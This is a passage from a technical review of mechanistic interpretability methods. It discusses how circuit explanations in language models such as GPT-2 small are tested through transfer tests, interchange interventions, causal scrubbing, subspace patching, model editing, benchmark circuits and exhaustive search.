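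The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many signals, but the signals that name mover 9.9 receives differ greatly between them. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, where "Kelly" is the right answer, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name because of that mark. In an ABBA prompt, the indirect object is the first item, and the signals seem to represent parallel structure more generally. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model tracks which side of "and" the repeated name is on.

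The researchers call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that matched their strongest examples significantly better than random text. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal.

A further experiment suggests that the same heads often carry different signals. mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits were grouped first by name order and then by language, because some signals were specific to a language.

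### Telling two mechanisms from two versions of one

These findings are compatible. The copying circuits differ in their edges because several sets of edges can do the copying, and the search picks one of them. The mixed circuits work on two tasks because they contain the edges for both. The IOI traces differ even where the heads are the same because they record what passes between the heads. The studies also changed the prompts in different ways. There is little reason to expect a model to copy rare words by a new method, but reordering the names changes which position it must avoid.

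A single circuit's score can't separate two mechanisms from two versions of one, and neither can the overlap between two circuits. The most informative test is to find circuits separately for each kind of prompt and then run every circuit on every kind, with the following precautions:

- The experimenter separates the prompts before the search, because a circuit found on a mixture may pass on both kinds.
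- Each search is repeated on new prompts of the same kind, to measure how well two circuits transfer when only the sample differs.
- Tests keep only the chosen edges and count scores above the model's as errors too.

If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, and clearly by more than circuits from repeated searches do, the model probably uses different mechanisms. If each works on the other's prompts despite low overlap, they are probably versions of the same mechanism. Combining the shared edges with those unique to one circuit, as Makou and colleagues did, then shows whether the differences matter mainly for one kind of prompt.

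The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. But the circuits for rare words were larger, and the other tests found no sign of a second mechanism.

When researchers don't know in advance how to divide their prompts, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping them by which edges score highest on each prompt. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this put most of the two variants' prompts into different groups. In four of those pairs, the circuits found on the groups also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs under random division. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random division.

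Even a careful transfer test can miss a difference between two mechanisms that use the same edges. To detect it, the experimenter has to exchange the signals those edges carry. Wang and colleagues exchanged the S-Inhibition heads' outputs between prompts with the two name orders, which made the name movers attend less to the subject's position in the other version.

The name movers can therefore use the signal from either order, and they respond as the original explanation predicts. This suggests that the two orders share one mechanism, at least between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers, with different values for the position to avoid. Different values would also produce different signals at head 9.9, so the two clusters alone are not evidence of two algorithms. The exchange doesn't show whether the model marks the names themselves the same way in both orders, which is where the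 descriptions by Franco and colleagues differ most.

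## Testing what the parts are said to do

A circuit can contain all the right heads and edges even if the explanation of what they compute is wrong. To test the explanation, researchers use it to predict the model's answer after they swap an activation between two prompts, then check whether the model gives that answer. In an ordinary patching experiment, they only measure how much the output changes.

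### Predicting the new answer

Suppose GPT-2 small is run on a clean prompt, shortened here to "Mary and John … John", and one of its activations carries the signal for which name to avoid. That activation might store the name's position in the sentence ("second"), the name itself ("John"), or the finished answer ("Mary"). An interchange intervention replaces the activation with its value from a run on another prompt. This can distinguish the three hypotheses because they predict different answers after the replacement.

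| Activation taken from | Answer if it stores the position to avoid | Answer if it stores the name to avoid | Answer if it stores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | John | Mary | Mary |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | John | John |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | John | no prediction | Bob |

If the position hypothesis is right, the swap in the top row should make the model complete the sentence incorrectly, because the activation then means "avoid the first name". The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

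When Wang and colleagues made the first two swaps with the S-Inhibition heads' outputs, the model on average gave higher logits to the names that the position hypothesis predicts. But the second swap also halved the logit difference, because the heads carry the name as well as its position. A score that only counts correctly predicted answers can therefore be high even when the explanation is incomplete.

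Researchers also have to guess which location stores which variable before they can test anything. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists this as a clear limitation, because researchers who guess wrong may miss structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. The experimenter makes every swap that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the explanation is right, instead of changing a variable and predicting a new answer.

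Suppose the input is three numbers. By hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D combines the two checks. Component C supposedly doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. C's output may come from any input at all. The full algorithm works backwards from the model's output:

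1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each component that matters according to the hypothesis, pick another random input that agrees with the reference on the value the component supposedly computes.
3. For the components that supposedly don't matter, use activations from an unrelated random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds into each important component, until every route reaches the input.
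5. Measure the loss (the model's prediction error) and average it over many reference inputs.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The score is 100% if the loss stays at the original model's level and 0% if it rises to the level obtained with randomly shuffled labels.

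These claims alone recovered 93% of the performance. Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information lowered the score to 88%, and adding one about the third head instead lowered it to 84%. Adding both lowered it to 72%, in a test that combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

The 72% overstates how well the scrubbed model performs. Its loss was 1.22, whereas giving every string a 26% probability of being balanced, the share of balanced strings in the data, yields a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed model does worse than this constant guess because it still assigns very high probability to its wrong answers.

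Redwood Research also tested the standard account of induction heads in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. An induction head attends from the second A in "A B … A" to B. In the simplest account, its query comes only from the second A's own vector, its key only from an earlier head that copies information about the previous token, and its value only from B's own vector.

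*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that replacing the induction heads' outputs with outputs from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are the share of this increase that each hypothesis avoids. The researchers scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately, then all together.

| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
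|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also use the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

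The simplest account fails mainly on the queries. Where the induction heads attend seems to depend on several recent tokens rather than just the current one. The researchers preferred the last version to the one with 91%, which scored higher but did not specify what the four untouched heads do.

Variengien's test of the IOI circuit, which gave a score of 50% compared with 87% for faithfulness, also used causal scrubbing. That version left all MLPs on the circuit's paths intact. A stricter version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, recovered 22%. According to Variengien, the gap from 87% arises because resampling does more damage here than averaging and because scrubbing selects paths rather than heads. In the original test, for example, the name movers could still receive the correct output of the induction heads directly, although the explanation has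 no such connection.

The scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 prompts, each average is uncertain by only about 6 points, so the drop from 87% is too large to be sampling noise. Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter too.

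One of the method's developers later admitted being "pretty confused" about what such percentages mean. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could mean either that an explanation was mostly right or that it was too incomplete to be useful.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A high score can also be misleading. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, and hypotheses that got more of the order wrong had larger errors.

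But some false hypotheses got perfect scores. Suppose a model should output 1 if two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same, but it always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. A false hypothesis says that only the second bit matters. To test it, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random. The model's output is now random, but still right half the time. The average error stays at 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance even though the model ignores the second bit.

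The same thing can happen in a model that does better than chance. In another example, the model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. Replacing that entry at random leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, lowers it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in the remaining quarter, so the average error is still 2. Comparing the error on each input before and after the replacement would show that the hypothesis is false, as would searching for the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows.

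Such cancellation is more likely when the model makes many mistakes, because a scrubbed model then has more room to improve on some inputs. Redwood Research describes a related risk in the IOI circuit, where leaving the negative name movers out of a hypothesis can make the other heads seem to explain more than they do.

Vague hypotheses can pass too. A hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. A wrong hypothesis can also pass if the test inputs are too narrow. If a program checks whether 1/x is smaller than 1/y, the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y gets a perfect score on positive numbers, even though the two rules give different answers for x = −1 and y = 2.

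Causal scrubbing also has trouble with features that usually occur together. For the bracket model, a hypothesis that left out the check for an opening bracket at the start still scored 88%, compared with 93% for one that included it. Without the better hypothesis for comparison, 88% might have seemed good enough.

### Patching a single direction

A variable such as the position to avoid probably doesn't fill the whole output of a layer. Many researchers think that models store such variables along particular directions in an activation. In subspace patching, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction. If v is a vector of length 1, a the clean activation and b the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

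a + (v·b − v·a) v

where v·a is the size of a along v. Geiger and colleagues developed a method for finding such directions, called distributed alignment search (DAS). It adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model give the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have values x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. So the network copies its input to its output through the third neuron. The table shows what happens when an experimenter runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5.

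| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the first neuron | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the second neuron | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch the third neuron | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first neuron changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. But the direction in the last row combines them, so when it is patched, the difference in the first neuron also changes the second, which produces the expected answer. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron a dormant pathway. The toy network of Grant and colleagues had a similar unit, which was active only after patching.

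This can easily happen in an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and then uses a matrix to convert them to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, so the hidden values can vary with the prompt along many directions without changing that output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the IOI position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in it that appeared to carry the signal. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream after layer 8, through which the signal from the S-Inhibition heads must pass. They patched between prompts with the two name orders at the last token. A reduction of more than 100% in the table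 means the wrong name has the higher average score after patching.

| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
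| The same, without the part that can't affect the name movers' queries | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no effect by itself. The three-neuron network shows the same pattern, which suggests that the patch created a signal the MLP doesn't normally send.

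The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, as the circuit explanation predicts. Subspace patching can therefore find a real variable, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that it has found one.

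### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but object to calling them illusions. They argue that a good representation can also include dimensions that later layers don't use, because training doesn't push a network to keep its activations out of them.

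They apply the check to the third neuron, which everyone agrees is the right one. Removing the part of the neuron's direction that can't affect the output changes it from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and keeps only 20% of the original effect, so the check would reject the correct neuron.

But the 20% depends on using the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the check can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction in this example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of the third neuron. In the IOI case, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's values with those of the residual stream, which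 are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. In their own study of a larger model, interchange intervention accuracy was around 85%, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that accounts for almost half of the logit difference would be important even if it couldn't change the answer alone.

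The two sides agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored the 2024 conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Neither side disputes that the direction can influence the output. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 small uses this MLP to send the position signal on ordinary prompts, which a claim about the IOI circuit requires.

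### Why a learned part can have more effect than the whole

Even the direction that passed the checks had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is split into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

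The effect of patching along a direction d is approximately

effect(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In the three-neuron network, Δ is (4, 0, 4), w is (0, 2, 1) and the formula is exact. Patching the third neuron changes the output by 4, and so does the misleading direction. The remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −4. The sum is 4, the effect of patching the whole layer.

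A direction can have a misleadingly large effect even without a fully dormant pathway. If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the full patch because it leaves out the part that would have moved the output back, not because it isolates the variable better.

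The training objective determines whether a method finds such directions. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the patch has reproduced the model's normal response. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with an objective whose target is the response the whole input would produce. They tested 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, at the last internal state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

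With cross-entropy, the learned directions exceeded that effect on almost all tasks. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, their effect was three times that of switching the review. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess. Earlier in the network, cross-entropy DAS also found effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect, much as it did in the layer-8 MLP. The IOI task with twenty names was an exception at the last state, where no single direction had as much effect as patching the whole state.

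A large excess means that the score combines what the model does with what the search has added, but it doesn't prove that the direction is meaningless. S2 hacking somewhat similarly mixed the circuit's work with information supplied by the ablation. Reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of the learned part shows the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that accuracy scores can hide it, because an answer that has already changed can't change again.

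### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Editing a model looks like an even stronger test than patching. Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL with their noise experiments, a method called causal tracing. They also developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by modifying one MLP layer. If W is the matrix that produces the layer's output, the edited matrix is

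W′ = W + abᵀ, with W′k = v

Here k is the activation that represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and v is an output that makes the model name a new city. The vectors a and b are chosen to satisfy this condition while changing other outputs as little as possible.

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing hardly predicts where edits work, although one would expect edits to work in the layer that stores the fact and fail elsewhere. As Makelov and colleagues describe the result, the editing method ROME succeeds even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

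Makelov and colleagues propose dormant pathways as the reason. They used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers that made the model give another landmark's city, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. As in the IOI case, the effect vanished when they removed the part of each direction that can't affect the output, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

They then showed that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions on a single direction. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on its own, this score fell below 0.001 for every edit. An edit can therefore succeed by using activation differences that the MLP normally discards, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

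The mismatch shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Changing a layer's output can override the answer even if the model originally retrieved the fact elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change facts that logically depend on it, as one would expect if the edit had changed the answer without replacing the stored fact.

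The mismatch doesn't show that causal tracing found the wrong layers. Tracing measures where restoring a clean activation helps the model recall a fact, and a model could use only a few layers to recall a fact even if edits to many layers could change its answer. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with replaced names does weaken the evidence for the layers tracing found, but an edit's success can't establish whether they are the right ones.

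### When the map does the computation

DAS searches for linear directions, but interchange interventions don't require this. A variable might be stored in a more complicated way, so researchers could allow any reversible mapping between an activation and the variables of their hypothesis. They would map the activations from both prompts to variables, swap the variable they want to test, map the result back to an activation and let the model continue. Sutter and colleagues (2025) report that almost any algorithm then fits the model.

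For example, suppose a layer contains both names from an IOI prompt but the model hasn't yet computed which one is repeated. A sufficiently powerful mapping can compute this itself and encode the result as a variable called "right answer". After the swap, it can return an activation that makes the model output the predicted name. The experiment then succeeds even though the mapping, rather than the layer, solved the task. The mapping needs only enough information to tell the prompts apart and a suitable activation for each answer.

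The same trick can give a false algorithm a perfect interchange score, because the mapping can label activations with whatever variables the algorithm uses. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes its answer.

Requiring the mapping to be linear makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but the test can then miss variables stored in other ways. The restriction also doesn't remove the problem completely. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that even a linear mapping can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy and may "learn the task".

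Testing a learned direction on new prompts doesn't fully solve this either. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their misleading IOI direction on names, objects, places and templates that they hadn't used to find it, and it still worked. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's answers.

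## Controls with a known answer: random circuits, compiled models and exhaustive search

A component that has learned nothing can pass a test, as the MLP with random weights shows, and a correct circuit can fail one. To measure either error, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, which trained language models don't provide. They therefore use random circuits, which should fail; circuits built into small models, which should pass; and networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit.

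### Three strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turn three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- For equivalence, the circuit must score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. The researchers accept anything between 40 and 60%.
- For independence, they remove the circuit and compare the remaining model's scores with the full model's, prompt by prompt. The circuit passes if they can detect no relationship between the two.
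- For minimality, they remove the circuit's edges one at a time. As a baseline, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges, which presumably does nothing useful. Each of the circuit's own edges should matter more than 90% of these random edges, and the circuit fails if any edge falls significantly short.

They tested six published circuits. Two belong to models compiled with Tracr. The induction circuit continues repeated text in a two-layer model.

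| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring circuit's only reported pass, on the minimality test, is doubtful. The paper's main text calls the circuit minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges matter significantly more than random ones.

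The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by definition because their scores are identical to the model's, which leaves no differences to count. The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit fails if it scores 0.001 too low on every prompt but passes if it scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half.

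A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the researchers find no evidence against it, so passing is easier with few prompts. The induction circuit's test set had only 40 texts. The measured dependence was 0.001 for both the induction circuit, which passed, and the IOI circuit, which failed. Shi and colleagues say they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real difference.

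The minimality test can reject a correct circuit because redundant edges look unnecessary when researchers remove them one at a time. However, redundancy can't fully explain why the IOI and greater-than circuits fail the test. When Shi and colleagues removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and 50% of the greater-than circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness. If those edges had been backups for one another, removing them together would have caused a larger loss.

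### Random circuits

The same circuits did well against random ones. Shi and colleagues built random circuits by adding paths from input to output until each one reached a chosen size, and drew 100 circuits for each comparison. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges.

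The 90% figure is less surprising than it sounds. If a task needs 50 edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Nearly every random circuit is therefore missing at least one edge the task needs. The comparison rules out that any large part of the model would do, but a circuit with many unnecessary edges can still pass easily.

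To test whether each circuit was necessary, the researchers compared removing it with removing random sets of edges of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing edges from outside it. When the random sets could also include the circuit's own edges, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

They then removed larger and larger random sets to see when this would do more damage than removing the circuit. It never did on the IOI and greater-than tasks. Even replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This happened when the replacement activations came from counterfactual prompts, but not when they were zeros.

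A likely explanation is that a model given only counterfactual activations produces its output for the counterfactual prompt. An IOI counterfactual contains three unrelated names, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be close to 0. If only the circuit receives those activations, the rest of the model still processes the original sentence, and parts of it that lower the correct name's score can push the difference below 0. As an invented example, suppose the model's difference is 3.5, and corrupting the whole model lowers it to 0 while corrupting only the circuit lowers it to −1. Shi and colleagues measure damage as the squared change in score, which is 12.25 for the whole model and 20.25 for the circuit. Corrupting only the circuit also reversed the model's preference for later years in the greater-than task, rather than just erasing it.

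Shi and colleagues suggest instead that every edge in the circuit may be essential, so removing any of them would do similar damage. That could explain equal damage but not less damage, and it conflicts with their finding that many edges are unnecessary. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

Ablating a circuit can also do more damage than ablating a random set even when the circuit isn't specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same capacity. But ablating the circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on its own, because the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Comparing a circuit with another task's circuit is therefore a stricter test than comparing it with a random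 one.

Changing the replacement values can also serve as a control. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model needed these neurons but got no detectable information about a particular city from them.

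Comparisons with random circuits also favour discovered circuits because a search picks the best of many candidates, and the chosen circuit may score well partly by fitting noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fairer baseline, the scores from running the same search on models with randomised weights. Researchers need about 20 randomised models to reach the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with 20 is 1/21, or 0.048.

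Random circuits also provide a baseline for stability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation, metric, prompt format and other choices for one task in one model. The discovered circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the searches found more than noise. But the discovered circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

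### Models with a built-in circuit

Compiled models give researchers a correct circuit to look for, although which edges belong to it can depend on the ablation used. But compiled models differ greatly from trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained model. In a model compiled with Tracr, most weights and activations are zero, and the model never stores several features in overlapping directions, which trained models are thought to do.

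Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, offer a compromise. They trained 86 small transformers to follow a given circuit but let training determine the weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers decide which heads and MLPs will play which part in the program.
2. They patch one part of the program and the corresponding component with values from another input, and train the transformer to give the program's new output.
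3. They patch components that have no assigned part, and train the transformer to keep its output unchanged.
4. They also train it to give the right output without any patching.

They added the third step to an earlier method. Without it, a transformer could respond correctly to every patch on its assigned components while unassigned components also contributed to its output. In their comparison, the earlier method left unassigned components with large effects. With the new step, they trained each of the 16 models in their main evaluation until it gave the required output after every tested patch.

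The resulting models resemble trained ones in some respects. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights of the first MLP layer have nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained transformer. They also ran Conmy and colleagues' search on new, ordinarily trained and Tracr models for 11 tasks, and ablated everything the search rejected. The new models' accuracy followed that of the ordinarily trained models more closely than the Tracr models' accuracy did.

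But each model is tiny and performs only one task. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and its circuit has three parts. One detects the repeated name, one passes on the signal and one raises the scores of the other names. The training also discourages backups, because the second step requires the output to change when an assigned component is patched, and it would not change if an unassigned component could take over. The models therefore lack the redundancy that makes the circuit in GPT-2 small hard to test.

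Some components outside the built-in circuits affect the output under zero ablation, but not under resampling or mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zero ablation is commonly considered unreliable.

Comparisons of search methods gave clearer results on these models than on circuits found by hand. Conmy and colleagues' search clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's nodes, whereas earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two. The search was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but the benchmark may underrate some gradient methods because the models' gradients were unusually small, possibly because of the strict training. Gupta and colleagues regard passing the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that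 fails on such simple models is unlikely to work on large ones.

### Overlap with a published circuit

For trained models, researchers often use a published circuit as the known answer. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, includes a necessity test and a comparison with random circuits, but it also counts recovery of the published components as evidence that a circuit is real. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) warns that manually found circuits may be unreliable, and shows that a circuit can contain most of the right components and still not work.

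The circuits that plain attribution patching found for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small were completely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges. The method had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which was essential for high faithfulness. An overlap score weights all edges equally, so missing this one hardly lowers the score.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also ran circuits on one another's tasks. In one task, the model completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". In another, it completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The nodes of these two tasks' circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no overlap score can predict both results.

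Overlap still correlated with faithfulness across all pairs of tasks, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of this correlation comes from pairs with very low or very high overlap, since circuits with almost no shared parts rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. At moderate overlap, researchers have to run a circuit on the other task to see whether it works. *CircuitKIT* reports overlap, recovered behaviour and sufficiency under ablation separately because they need not agree.

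### Checking every candidate

In a small enough network, a computer can test every possible circuit. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output has 18 connections, and therefore 262,144 (2¹⁸) subsets of connections.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues ran such a search on small networks trained to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, more than one circuit reproduced a network's output without error, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could pass interchange tests on the same network. Researchers therefore face this ambiguity whether they first find a circuit and then interpret it, or first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

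One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "true", and AND if the threshold is 0.7.

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong examines whether further tests can narrow the choice between circuits. The networks it studies learn logic gates such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits gave the right answer for all four input combinations, and neither adding noise nor trying inputs far outside the usual range singled out one of them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, then divides the network into a circuit and everything outside it, and patches each in turn.

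| Score | Patch | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | clean circuit into a corrupted run | the clean answer returns |
| Necessity | corrupted circuit into a clean run | the clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | clean surroundings into a corrupted run | the clean answer does not return |
| Independence | corrupted surroundings into a clean run | the clean answer remains |

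Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence. Circuits with those same neurons but different connections still tied on all four scores. The tests in the first and last rows both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, but their results can differ because the part that the experimenter doesn't patch is recomputed and can respond to the patch.

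Testing every circuit in a language model is impossible, but Yavuz tested every subset of a small group of neurons. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched each of their 4,096 subsets with activations from a question about the first step alone. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

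Changing the model's preferred answer rarely required the full group. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and model, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit had led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative. It makes sense, though, because a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, which leaves more for a second subset.

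### Two IOI circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched all of GPT-2 small for alternative circuits. After finding one IOI circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name the higher score on every prompt.

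Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The real circuits share about twice as many, despite the penalty, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit over 20 searches, but those edges alone were over 90% accurate.

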